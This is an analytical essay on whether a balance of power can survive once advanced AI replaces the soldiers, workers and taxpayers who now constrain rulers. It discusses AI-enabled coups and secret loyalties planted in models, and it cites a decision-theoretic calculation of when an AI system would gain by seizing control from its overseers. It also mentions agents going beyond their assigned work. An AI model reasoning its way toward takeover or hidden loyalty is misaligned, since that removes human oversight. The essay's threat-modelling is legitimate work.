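# Whether a New Balance of Power Can Form After AI Weakens the Old Checks

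## What a stable balance of power is, and what it would mean to restore one

A balance of power is a distribution of power in which no actor can impose its will on all the others. The phrase comes from European diplomacy. *Balance of Power*, an old encyclopaedia article, quotes the jurist Emer de Vattel, who said a balance existed when no state was able "absolutely to predominate and prescribe laws to the others". According to the article, the forces need not be equal, as long as another state or a league of states can block the plans of the strongest. The idea also applies within a country, to the relations between presidents, generals, courts, companies and voters.

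Exercising power today requires the cooperation of many people. A president who wants to rule by decree needs soldiers and police officers to enforce the decrees, officials to administer them and taxpayers to fund it all, and any of these people may refuse. Other large undertakings also need many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Ball (2026) argues that AI may end this dependence, in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post on an OpenAI blog that gives his own views, not the company's. Autonomous weapons could do the work of soldiers, AI systems could run the bureaucracy, and data centres could replace the revenue from taxes on human work. A ruler would then have far fewer people to persuade, which raises the question of whether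 anything else could hold that ruler back.

### Checks, supports and leverage

A check is anything that stops or punishes an actor who tries to take more power. In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, sorts checks into three kinds: formal checks such as laws and elections, hard-power checks such as the spread of money and weapons among many people, and soft checks such as access to information. She notes that losing one makes the others easier to erode. For example, a court ruling has little effect on a president who controls all the armed force and most of the news.

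Each check depends on a support, which is the fact that makes the check work. For example, a constitutional ban on a third term is a check, and part of its support is that many officers would refuse to guard a president who ignored it. James Madison, whom Ball quotes, doubted that "parchment barriers" alone could hold back people in power. Similarly, the worry about AI is that it can remove a check's support while leaving the text of the constitution unchanged.

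Leverage is the ability to make another actor worse off by withholding something, as in a strike, or by doing harm, as with a missile. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models both kinds mathematically in bargaining between humans and AI, and two of its results also apply to bargaining between people. First, the force of a threat depends on its size relative to what the other side can produce, so a threat of fixed size weakens as its target grows. Second, if several identical groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. Leverage therefore goes to whoever controls a chokepoint, a supply that the other side cannot get elsewhere. AI may keep needing humans for a long time without most of them having any leverage.

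A stable equilibrium is a situation that no actor gains by leaving, given what the others would do, and that recovers from small shocks. It does not require goodwill. The political scientist Adam Przeworski illustrates this in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999) with an imaginary country where a coin toss decides who governs. In the short run, the loser would do better to rebel, and the winner would do better never to toss the coin again. Both may still abide by the coin toss without an outside enforcer, provided that each has a good enough chance of winning later and that fighting would do them enough harm.

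### Stability, justice and two kinds of balance

A stable arrangement can be unjust under this definition. A tyranny can be stable even if its subjects hate it, as long as each of them expects a revolt to fail. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how AI could strengthen such a tyranny. AI workers could make strikes ineffective and even replace the people who had backed the coup, so that the new rulers would be accountable to nobody.

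The present balance is not especially just either. 80,000 Hours counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections. But power is spread out. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent. Restoring a balance like this one is a fairly modest aim. It would leave many existing wrongs in place but also leave people some means of fighting them.

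The aim has two parts: a horizontal balance between powerful actors of the same kind, such as states or AI companies, and a vertical balance between those who govern or own AI and the people subject to them. Hadshar makes much the same distinction in her notes on what checks and balances are for. She considers three possible purposes: to keep any one actor from getting too much power, to prevent unchecked power, and to preserve something like kindness within the system as a whole. She prefers the last. She thinks kindness between equals requires rules and some way to enforce them, such as a state that polices criminals or a village that shuns a man who beats his wife. Kindness between levels requires a flow of information (votes, polls, letters to representatives) and something that aligns the upper level with the lower one, which might be mutual dependence.

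"Kindness" is a loose word for all this, and Hadshar offers the scheme as a first pass. Still, the purpose we assign to checks affects which outcomes count as success. Four evenly matched dictators are a success if checks exist only to keep one actor from getting too much power, but a failure if checks exist to prevent unchecked power, because nobody checks any of them at home.

### Who the powerful actors are

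States have armies, and they can regulate or seize the companies on their territory. AI companies build and run the systems, and they may use capabilities internally that they have not released. The leaders of states and AI companies are separate actors because their interests can differ from those of their institutions. For example, a president may want military AI systems that obey the president over the law, and a company executive may want models with a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against the models' stated rules. 80,000 Hours describes how such a loyalty could spread from one generation of models to the next until it reached systems inside governments and armies.

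AI systems may also belong on the list. Ball cites the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI agents can go beyond their assigned work and use what other agents have found, even when their operators neither foresaw nor approved it. This is far from a bid for political power, but it makes it unwise to assume that every actor in the balance will be a person or an organisation of people.

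### When a grab for power pays

A simple model covers all of these actors. An actor who leaves things as they are keeps a share worth R. An actor who tries to seize total power gets V with probability q and nothing otherwise. The attempt is worth qV on average, so it is unattractive while q is below R/V. If R = 20 and V = 100, this limit is 20 percent, and an actor who thinks it has a 15 percent chance of success does better not to try. If V rises to 200 and R stays the same, the limit drops to 10 percent and the same actor now has reason to try.

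Advanced AI could change every term. It could raise q, because a plotter with an AI workforce has fewer people to win over, and it could raise V, because the winner would take a much larger economy. But growth alone does no damage, since the limit stays at 20 percent if R doubles along with V. *Democracy as an equilibrium* (Przeworski 2005) similarly argues that democracy is fragile in poor countries and secure in rich ones because people in rich countries have too much to lose by turning against it. In Przeworski's earlier figures, democracies with an income per head under $1,000 (in 1985 dollars) had an expected life of about eight years, and none had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina in 1976, at $6,055. Whether wealth from AI would have the same stabilizing effect depends on who gets it. A boom that increases what a usurper could take, but not what everyone else receives,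 makes seizing power more attractive.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, makes a similar calculation for an AI system that could take over from its human overseers. Suppose the system gains one unit per period, values each period 1 percent less than the one before, and faces a 1 percent chance per period that humans shut it down for good. Continued obedience is worth about 50 units to it. A takeover is worth 99 units minus whatever the system uses up in the attempt, so taking over is the better choice if it uses up less than about 49. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, but the grab model allows for failure. With 50 as R and 99 as V, a takeover is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 51 percent, so a system that put its chance at 50 percent or less would not try, even if the attempt used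 up nothing. This is a reason to care about how well human institutions can resist a takeover, as well as about AI systems' goals.

The model leaves out a good deal, including the losses that a failed grab usually brings. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026), a statistical model of coups, includes a cost that participants bear when a coup fails. Adding such a cost, k, to the grab model changes the limit to (R + k)/(V + k). With R = 20, V = 100 and k = 30, the limit rises from 20 to about 38 percent. Punishment after the fact can therefore deter a grab that nobody can prevent.

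The model also treats q as a known number, but in practice plotters have to guess it and can guess wrong. In Baker and colleagues' model, a coup succeeds when the share of people who join it is at least as large as the strength of the regime, which each person sees only through a noisy signal. Some regimes are so weak that they fall whatever anyone does, and some are so strong that they survive even if everyone joins. In between, the outcome depends on how many people join, and each person has to guess what the others will do. An actor who overestimates the odds may attempt a power grab that isn't worthwhile at the true odds. A quiet period doesn't prove that a regime is safe, either. Coup attempts have become rarer while their success rate has stayed fairly steady, and stronger regimes, smaller prizes or changes in what plotters know could each explain that.

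Pride is harder to put into numbers. A leader may want to rule for its own sake, and V then depends on how much that leader values ruling, which no rival can measure.

The model assumes that R is safe, so it leaves out the fear that someone else will seize power first. This may be its most serious omission. If there is an even chance that a rival will do so and leave the actor with nothing, staying put is worth 10 instead of 20, and the limit falls from 20 to 10 percent, even though the prize and the actor's own strength have not changed. 80,000 Hours warns of a "scramble for power" in which each side tries to seize control because it thinks the others are about to, and adds that campaigns against the concentration of power could set one off. Saklakov derives a two-sided version in which no stable peace exists if an AI system would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, because humans who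 foresee the attempt will try to shut the system down first.

Agreements could calm such fears, but they run into the commitment problem. A deal that would benefit all sides fails because one side will later be able to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. Przeworski uses this problem to explain why rivals do not divide the spoils and appoint a permanent dictator. No contract can cover every case, and the dictator would use control over the cases it missed to weaken everyone else. Verification, which lets one party confirm that another is keeping to an agreed limit, can expose cheating. It does less about a party that keeps every promise until it is strong enough to stop. In Mohseni's model, a device that binds the rising side is most likely to work if the parties build it while the other side still has leverage. Much therefore depends on the interim period, the time between AI's first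 serious weakening of the old checks and the moment when some actor could rule without the others. One argument is that an emergent equilibrium, a stable arrangement that many actors produce by adjusting separately and none of them designs, would form during that time.

### Four tests for a new balance

If software really does replace the soldiers and the clerks, nobody can restore the old balance by bringing back its old supports. To restore it would mean to find new supports for an arrangement that does the same job. Four tests can settle how closely a new arrangement resembles the present one:

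1. No actor can dominate the rest.
2. Several independent actors persist.
3. Ordinary people keep real influence.
4. People can correct mistakes without violence.

An arrangement fails the test of domination if some actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all rivals combined and keep them subdued. The likely result is a singleton, a world with one top-level decision-maker that no rival can challenge. Ball's standard is slightly stricter because it also rules out domination by a "small set of actors," such as a cartel. His standard allows unequal power, and he compares the American founders' design to a solar system, where moons orbit planets and planets orbit a sun.

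A multipolar world has several powers, none of which can overcome the rest. Persistence needs a separate test because mergers and conquests can reduce the number of powers, and because the powers can be separate in name only. For example, five companies whose models all carry the same secret loyalty are effectively one actor.

Suppose three states each have an automated army and a treasury funded by data centres. Each holds a third of the world's wealth, so R is 33 and V is 100, and each puts its chance of conquering the other two at 10 percent, far below the limit of 33 percent. No state attacks, none can dominate, and all three persist. But the rulers of each state don't need the inhabitants' labour, and the inhabitants don't serve in the army, where they could refuse orders. The arrangement therefore meets the criteria for domination and persistence but fails the one for ordinary people's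 influence. It is open to an old complaint against the doctrine of the balance of power, that subjects who must obey hardly care how many sovereigns give the orders.

The three states might still hold elections. Ball expects that people could lose their power while voting continued, and Qureshi, who presents an interview with Hadshar, writes that the most important political question may be whether elections continue to matter. Przeworski's account of voting suggests why they might not. He treats a vote as partly a forecast, from which both sides can learn who would probably win a fight. Once fighting a war depends on professionals and technical skill, the number of voters on each side no longer predicts the winner, and those who win an election may have nothing to frighten the losers with.

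The idea of peaceful correction goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who defended democracy as the only system in which citizens can get rid of governments without bloodshed. It applies to errors of policy and morals as much as to bad rulers. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. It adds that human dictators die, but a government run by AI systems could preserve a dictator's values indefinitely. The need for peaceful correction conflicts with stability, because an arrangement that recovers from every shock will also recover from attempts to reform it. Designers of new supports therefore have to make it hard to grab power without making it equally hard for people to change their government or their minds in ordinary ways.

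## Why the present balance holds, and which of its supports AI removes

The present balance rests on at least five supports. Rulers need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. States and owners need workers and taxpayers. Large organisations are inefficient, and their know-how leaks to rivals. Constitutions help citizens agree on when to resist together. Nuclear weapons deter conquest. AI could replace soldiers and workers outright, but its effect on the other three supports is less direct and harder to predict.

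### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Under the constitution, a president must end martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it, so the outcome depended on whether 151 of the 300 members could meet and vote. Police closed the gates, so some members climbed the fence. Special forces arrived by helicopter and broke windows to enter the building, while staff blocked the corridors with furniture. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 members, 18 of them from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The troops withdrew, and Yoon lifted martial law before dawn. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following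 April.

The army had more than enough force to stop the vote. Kwak Jong-geun, who headed its Special Warfare Command, testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag people out. Kwak took "people" to mean the Assembly's members, thought the order unlawful and did not carry it out. Yoon disputed this account. A colonel in another command testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. Most soldiers, however, went where their officers sent them but did little once there. The Constitutional Court later said that the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police acted passively. The members needed only a couple of hours, so the soldiers' slowness gave them enough time.

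Robots that obeyed the president would have acted without delay. Forethought names three risk factors that could make human reluctance irrelevant. The first is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce openly obeys one leader above the law and the institution it works for. The second is secret loyalty. The third is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most powerful AI for weapons design, hacking or political strategy.

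Singular loyalty could come about without any plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because of a threat from a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, which seems reasonable because the head of state is the formal commander. Nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so years later the robots may carry out an illegal order.

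If an AI system is secretly loyal to someone, the people who deploy it don't know they are helping that person, so officers who would refuse to join a coup may spend years installing the equipment for one. Exclusive access to AI could make a coup possible even if the army is still made up of humans. A company with fully automated factories could build weapons without employing anyone who might alert the authorities. Or plotters could hack an AI adviser that most officers use and have it tell them all at the same moment that the coup already has the army's backing. Coups often succeed because they look certain to succeed, so the false report could win the plotters that backing.

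All three risk factors require AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025, when Forethought published its analysis. The two kinds of loyalty also require governments and armies to deploy AI widely. Until then, plotters still need people to help them, and the number they need matters a lot.

### How many people a grab needs

The grab model from the previous section can be extended to include these people. Suppose that a grab needs the help of m people, that a single refusal ruins it, and that each person complies with probability 0.9 whatever the others do. The probability of success is then

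q = 0.9^m

With m = 50, q is about 0.5 percent. With m = 5, it is 59 percent. If staying put is worth 20 and total power is worth 100, as before, a grab is worthwhile when q is above 20 percent. That happens when the grab needs 15 people or fewer, since q is 20.6 percent with 15 people and 18.5 percent with 16. A government could therefore automate most of a large conspiracy's work without making a grab worthwhile, and then make it worthwhile by automating one more job.

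Loyalty matters as much as numbers. If each person complies with probability 0.99, a plot that needs 50 people succeeds about 60 percent of the time. This is why dictators promote relatives and old friends. AI systems with singular loyalty would push the probability of compliance close to 1. Secret loyalty in AI systems would let plotters use people who don't know there is anything to refuse, and exclusive access to AI would reduce the number of people needed.

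The formula depends heavily on people deciding independently, which soldiers seldom do. Each wants to know what the others will do, because it is dangerous to be the only one who refuses or the only one who joins. Forethought attributes the rarity of coups in mature democracies partly to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too. In the extreme case, all fifty people make the same choice because they share the same belief about who will win. Each still complies with probability 0.9, but q is now 90 percent instead of 0.5 percent, and would stay at 90 percent if the plot needed five hundred people.

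The formula also assumes that the plotters need all fifty people. If they can succeed despite as many as five refusals, and people still decide independently, their chance of success rises from 0.5 percent to about 62 percent. Correlation can then hurt the plotters as well as help them, because one visible refusal may persuade others to refuse, and the plot may lose thirty people instead of five. In Seoul, members of the Assembly broadcast the night's events live, so soldiers, police and the public could see that the takeover was going badly.

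Correlation is a much bigger problem with AI. Fifty copies of the same model have had the same training and will usually respond to an order in the same way, so they provide about as much protection as one soldier. If the model is reliably law-abiding, that protection may be very good, which is the argument for training AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. But a single flaw or hidden loyalty would affect all fifty copies.

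### Workers and taxpayers

Most governments also depend on taxing what people earn and spend, so they gain from good schools, working courts and a healthy population. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful actors look after ordinary people because people bring them a return, through taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power. AI that does the same work for less would remove the first reason. Many parents would still want a human teacher for their children, for example, but the state would no longer earn anything back by paying for the school.

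The argument takes its name from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. One cause is that rulers can collect the money without developing the population. Drago and Laine expect the curse of AI to be stronger. Oil will run out, which gives its owners a reason to train people for other work, and people have to extract it. With capable robots, neither would be true of AI. They suggest that an early sign would be a state drawing a share of its revenue from AI companies similar to what oil provides in Norway (about 30 percent) or Saudi Arabia (75 percent). In 2022, taxes on all companies made up an average of 11.5 percent of state revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A state that reached the oil states' shares with AI would be on its way to depending on AI companies instead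 of on its citizens.

The record of oil states is mixed, however, even among autocracies. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person per year from natural resources, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, explain Oman's generosity by credible threats of revolt, which suggests that rulers who don't need their people's taxes may still spend money on them to prevent unrest.

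Drago and Laine doubt that this would work under advanced AI. Rulers who make concessions under threat can return to repression once the threat has passed, and better surveillance and cheap armed drones would make a revolt easier to detect and defeat. The economic support therefore depends on the military one. Omanis had some leverage even though they did not pay taxes, because the sultan could not be sure of putting down a revolt. That uncertainty would shrink if machines did the fighting.

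*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on a coup or a dictator. It says that people keep the economy, the state and culture roughly in line with what they want both explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. For over a century, about 60 percent of US national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending now makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies serve human wants mainly because people have wages to spend. If those wages disappear, people lose much of their influence, even if nobody has decided to take it away.

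The loss could be hard to notice. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or state payments, crime falls and public services improve, while a growing share of economic activity has little to do with what people want. In the harsher version, people cannot afford land or energy because AI systems put both to more profitable use.

People can lose leverage over their government without becoming poorer. Suppose a government has an income of 100, of which 80 comes from its people's work and spending. A tax strike by everyone would cost it 80 percent of its income. If AI raises the total to 1,000 and the people still provide 80, the same strike would cost it 8 percent. The strike is then a much weaker threat, as Mohseni's bargaining model predicts for a threat of fixed size.

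Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would not solve the problem by taxing AI and paying everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would depend less on them, so it would gain economic leverage over the people who are supposed to control it.

Some dependence would remain. People would still have their votes and whatever property they owned, and they might do physical work for some time if robots improved more slowly than software. States would also come to depend on the companies that provided their revenue, and those companies would depend on suppliers of chips and energy. This leverage could support a horizontal balance, but only a few companies would hold it, so it would do little for the vertical one.

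Technology has shifted this dependence before. Drago and Laine retell the example of bronze, which was effective in war but so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons. That elite dominated the battlefield and therefore held power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. If they are right, mass participation in politics owes much to states' need for large numbers of people, and ideals of equality were helped by circumstances that may not last.

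### The costs of size and the spread of know-how

Why rulers depend on the people below them is a separate question from why no single company or country has outgrown all the others. Size has large advantages, so a small lead should grow. In *Vitalik*, a translated essay first published in December 2025 as *The Balance of Power*, the Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2026) gives the example of an actor with twice the resources of a rival. If it can make slightly more than twice the progress, it will have 2.02 times the resources a year later. At that growth rate of 1 percent a year, the ratio would double in about 70 years.

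Buterin names two forces that have held this process back. One is diseconomies of scale, which make organisations work less well as they grow. Departments pursue their own interests, messages take longer to arrive, and distance adds costs. The other is diffusion, the spread of ideas and skills from leaders to followers. Employees take what they know to new jobs, poorer countries catch up through trade, companies reverse-engineer their competitors' products, and spies steal secrets.

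AI could weaken both. The head of a large company today cannot read every report or watch every manager, and the managers have their own careers to consider. Copies of an AI system could share information almost instantly and, if their training worked as intended, would have no private ambitions. In Buterin's account, automation lets an organisation carry out tasks on a global scale with very few people, which makes coordination easier. Rapid technical progress also makes size a greater advantage.

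The change in diffusion is more subtle. Ideas may spread more widely than ever on the internet, but control over technology spreads less. Companies that sold machines used to hand them over to buyers who could open them up and copy them. A company that sells access to an AI model over the internet keeps the model on its own computers, and its customers can use it for years without learning how it works. Automation also threatens the most ordinary way that know-how spreads, which is people changing jobs. AI researchers take what they know to competitors, but the AI systems that replace them would not. Forethought adds that companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and that a gap of months would matter much more if AI began to speed up its own development.

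But neither force would vanish. Models are files that a thief can copy, and a stolen model comes with most of the skill of the workforce it replaced. Huge AI organisations may also still have internal conflict. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI work to be too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee closely. That seems like a new diseconomy of scale, because a company whose managers cannot tell what a million AI agents are doing has a problem that a smaller competitor may not have.

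Governments and companies restrain one another only if they remain separate, so merging their interests can remove a check even if neither grows. Buterin also thinks that some technology leaders in the United States have moved from defending their independence from the government to using the government for their own purposes, and that this has made an already powerful state stronger.

### A shared line for resistance

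Citizens outnumber rulers in every country, so a ruler's safety depends on citizens failing to act together. The political scientist Barry Weingast, in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), models this as a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can respect both groups or abuse one, for example by seizing its property. Each group then decides whether to resist. A group gives something up by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups take part.

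Suppose an abuse leaves its victims 3 units worse off, and resisting leaves each group 1 unit worse off. If the ruler abuses only one group, the other gains nothing today by fighting and may even receive a share of what the ruler takes. The victims know this, so they don't resist alone, and the abuse continues. The groups could protect one another if each expected to be the next victim, but they would need to agree on what counts as an abuse, and they may disagree about religion, taxes and almost everything else.

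In Weingast's account, a constitution helps by marking certain acts as ones that everybody should resist, whoever the victim is. His main historical example is England in the 1680s. The Tories tolerated the Crown's attacks on their opponents, the Whigs, until James II turned on the Tories as well. The two parties then joined to remove him, and the settlement that followed listed things that no king was allowed to do. A later king who did any of them could expect both parties to resist, and so had good reason not to try.

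South Korea's martial law clause worked in much the same way. It set a simple test, a majority vote of the members, and nobody had to agree with the opposition's policies to help meet it. Eighteen members of the president's party could vote against him on that question alone. Officers could also see when the legal position had changed.

AI could interfere with each step of the process without changing the text of such clauses. People have to know that the ruler has crossed the line, and personalised propaganda could leave different groups with different accounts of what happened. They also need to understand where the line is, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that laws drafted and interpreted by AI systems could become too complicated for people to follow without AI help. A ruler could also avoid any single dramatic breach. Forethought notes that governments often lack the staff to use their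 legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour would allow a leader to enforce minor rules against every opponent while leaving supporters alone, with no single prosecution serving as an obvious signal to resist.

Joint resistance must also have a chance of working. In the example, two groups that each expect to lose 3 will give up 1 to resist if the chance of success is above one in three. If AI surveillance means they must give up 2, the chance has to be above two in three. If a robot army can defeat both groups together, they have no chance, even if they agree perfectly about the constitution. Weingast's support therefore depends on the first two, because people must already have leverage for a constitution to help them agree on when to use it.

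AI could also help citizens here by explaining a complicated decree within minutes, checking official claims and helping strangers organise. This may be the easiest of the five supports for AI to strengthen, provided that people have access to systems their government does not control.

### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons protect the horizontal balance between states. A country that attacks a nuclear power risks losing its own cities, and it will take that risk seriously as long as some of the victim's weapons are likely to survive the first attack. Nuclear states therefore hide some of their weapons, especially in submarines. Britain always keeps at least one of its four missile submarines at sea.

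The earlier formula for the loss from a failed attack shows why this has been so effective. If R and V are still 20 and 100, and the loss k is 1,000 for the destruction of the attacker's cities, an attacker would have to be about 93 percent sure of destroying or stopping every weapon before an attack was worthwhile.

AI could bring that certainty closer in two ways. The first is submarine detection. A submarine leaves faint traces in sound, in magnetic fields and on the surface of the sea, and sensors collect far more data than human analysts can examine. AI could find patterns in the data and direct underwater drones to follow the submarines it found. Suppose an attacker must locate five submarines and has a 90 percent chance of finding each. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all five is 59 percent, as in the plot that needed five people. If the attacker instead relies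 on one new method that finds either all five or none, the chance of finding all five is 90 percent. So a single breakthrough in detection would be more dangerous than a series of separate successes, although even 90 percent is below the limit in this example.

The second is missile defence, where AI could help tell warheads from decoys and assign interceptors within seconds. A defence that stops each warhead with probability 0.9 has about a one in 38,000 chance of stopping all of 100 warheads, but a 35 percent chance of stopping all of ten. Detection and defence are therefore much more threatening together than either is alone, because a defence that would almost certainly fail to stop a full attack might still stop the weak retaliation of a country that had already lost most of its weapons.

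This support will probably last longer than the others. Light and radio waves travel only short distances through seawater, and AI cannot change that. The defender can also use AI to make submarines quieter, design decoys and move land-based missiles unpredictably, and it can build more warheads. Most importantly, an attacker cannot test a first strike under real conditions before launching it. A general's estimate of a 95 percent chance of success may be wrong, and the government would find out only by attacking, when it could lose its cities.

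Still, a weakening deterrent can be dangerous before it fails. A country that fears for its submarines may authorize its commanders to launch at the first warning, which makes an accidental war more likely. It may also decide to act while its weapons still work. In the grab model, this fear of being second halved the limit.

Nuclear weapons also leave large gaps. They deter invasion, but a country can hardly threaten nuclear war because a rival's economy is growing too fast. They don't protect citizens from their own government. And they protect whoever controls the state, so if coup leaders took over a nuclear power, they would inherit its deterrent, and foreign governments that wanted to help the population would have to stay out.

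### Would the supports really disappear?

Norway is the strongest counterexample to the economic argument, because it became rich in oil and stayed democratic. A commenter on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* used it to argue that AI wealth need not destroy a democracy that is already rich. The commenter expected that even if oil rent rose to 95 percent of Norway's economy, redistribution would leave the poorest tenth of Norwegians better off than the richest tenth in any large Western country today. People who already have most of what they want for themselves have less to gain from a coup. Przeworski's finding that rich democracies rarely fall is consistent with this argument.

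Drago and Laine reply that few countries could copy Norway. Before it found oil, it had a capable civil service, little corruption, an active press, and a strong democracy that had been stable since independence in 1905. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This reply shows only that Equatorial Guinea could not have become Norway. The objection concerned countries that are already rich and democratic, and the study supports the objection in their case. The countries that lead in AI today include the United States, a rich democracy, and China, an autocracy, so the objection may apply to the United States but not to China.

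Another commenter replied that money is not the only motive for seizing power. Factions may also do it because they fear what their opponents will do to them, and such fears could grow once rulers no longer have to worry about revolts or sabotage. A third commenter thought that generosity could resist material incentives for a time but not for decades, because people in power would eventually ask why they were supporting so many people they did not need. This is a guess about human nature, and Norway's half-century of oil income is some evidence against it.

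The more serious difficulty is that Norway tests little of the problem. The commenter who raised the example admitted that it is a single case, with an oil rent far below 95 percent of the economy. About 70 percent of the state's revenue still comes from elsewhere. Oil money also did not replace the country's soldiers, police officers or tax inspectors, so a Norwegian prime minister who tried to abolish elections would still have needed them. Norway shows that a good democracy can survive when one support weakens while the rest remain. Advanced AI might weaken several supports at once, which no country has experienced.

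Another argument is that although AI could remove the supports, armies and governments probably won't let it do so soon. Drago and Laine list regulation, sceptical managers, high costs, unions and weak competition as barriers to automation in companies. Most of these barriers are higher in government. A ministry won't go bankrupt if a rival ministry adopts AI faster, and many of its procedures are fixed by law. Armies also have reason to be careful, since a weapon that misreads an order can kill the wrong people. When Forethought wrote in 2025, human operators of existing military AI systems were still responsible for keeping within the law.

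Competition could lead armies to abandon this caution. Forethought expects AI researchers to speed up military technology so much that a country which held back would fear defeat. A war or the threat of one could also shorten testing. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials in government, if successfully controlled, would not take bribes, build their own bases of power or challenge a leader on grounds of conscience. A leader who wants control will see the last two as advantages, and may first automate the offices most likely to object, such as an electoral commission or the guards at a parliament.

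The average pace of automation may therefore be a poor guide to safety, which depends on how many people must cooperate for a particular power grab to succeed. That number can fall to five while the government still employs millions. In the past, a few battalions were sometimes enough, but only where they could keep other forces from intervening, so a large human army would still be an obstacle if it was willing to fight. Slow adoption delays the danger most reliably when it extends to the units around the capital and the people who control the AI systems.

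### How the loss of one check weakens the others

Each support discussed so far depends on another, which may be the best reason to worry about losing even some of them. Hadshar argues that losing one check makes the others easier to erode. This builds on an idea from Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, who considers the undermining of older checks the most important general cause of concentrated power.

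Suppose a power grab must get past a court, an army and a free press, and each independently lets it through half the time. It succeeds in 12.5 percent of attempts, below the limit of 20 percent. If the army stops being an obstacle, the success rate rises to 25 percent, and the grab becomes worthwhile. If judges and journalists are also easier to frighten without an army that might take their side, and each lets the grab through 70 percent of the time, it succeeds in 49 percent of attempts. In this example, the indirect damage adds 24 percentage points to the success rate, about twice the 12.5 points added by the loss of the army itself.

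Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can run in any direction, so the remaining institutions would not necessarily correct the damage. A state can regulate a powerful industry, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both laws and public attitudes. An AI company that grew rich by replacing workers could do the same, and the workers would have less money to oppose it. Efforts to protect one institution can also make another more vulnerable. A government with the power to shield its citizens from AI propaganda would have considerable power over what they read.

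The same dependence can help the defenders, as it did in Seoul. The members had time to vote because the soldiers were reluctant, and the vote then gave the soldiers a lawful reason to leave. If robots had emptied the building in ten minutes, there would have been no vote, and any officer elsewhere who wanted to refuse orders would have had to do so without its legal support.

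## Whether several powers can coexist or one must win

A new balance of power needs at least two powers that can hold out against each other. Some people who study AI expect that only one will remain. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research, so the leader pulls further ahead.
2. A large enough lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Whoever has a decisive strategic advantage will use it.

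If all three premises are true, the world ends up with a singleton, even if people build new supports for a balance of power in the meantime. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, concerns only what an actor could do. The argument needs its last premise because an actor with that advantage could still leave its rivals alone.

### How a lead grows

An economy that grows by the same percentage every year follows the equation dx/dt = kx, where x is its size or capability. If two economies grow this way at the same rate, one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. Real economies have grown roughly like this in recent history, doubling about every 30 years.

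In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson explains how AI could break this pattern. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do the work people do, with robots for the physical part, a country could spend its output on more chips and robots, which would produce more output. Larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

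The simplest equation in which size raises the growth rate is

dx/dt = x²

and its solution, for a starting value x₀, is

x(t) = x₀/(1 − x₀t)

A leader that starts at 2 and a follower that starts at 1 then develop as follows:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 0.49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

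The leader would become infinitely capable at t = 0.5, so the equation can only describe growth before energy, materials or ideas run short.

The ratio may also overstate the follower's disadvantage. The leader reaches a capability of 10 at t = 0.4 and the follower at t = 0.9. The leader reaches 100 at t = 0.49 and the follower at t = 0.99. The follower always reaches each level exactly 0.5 later. If growth stops at some ceiling, the follower gets there too, and the leader's advantage disappears unless the leader has done something irreversible in the meantime.

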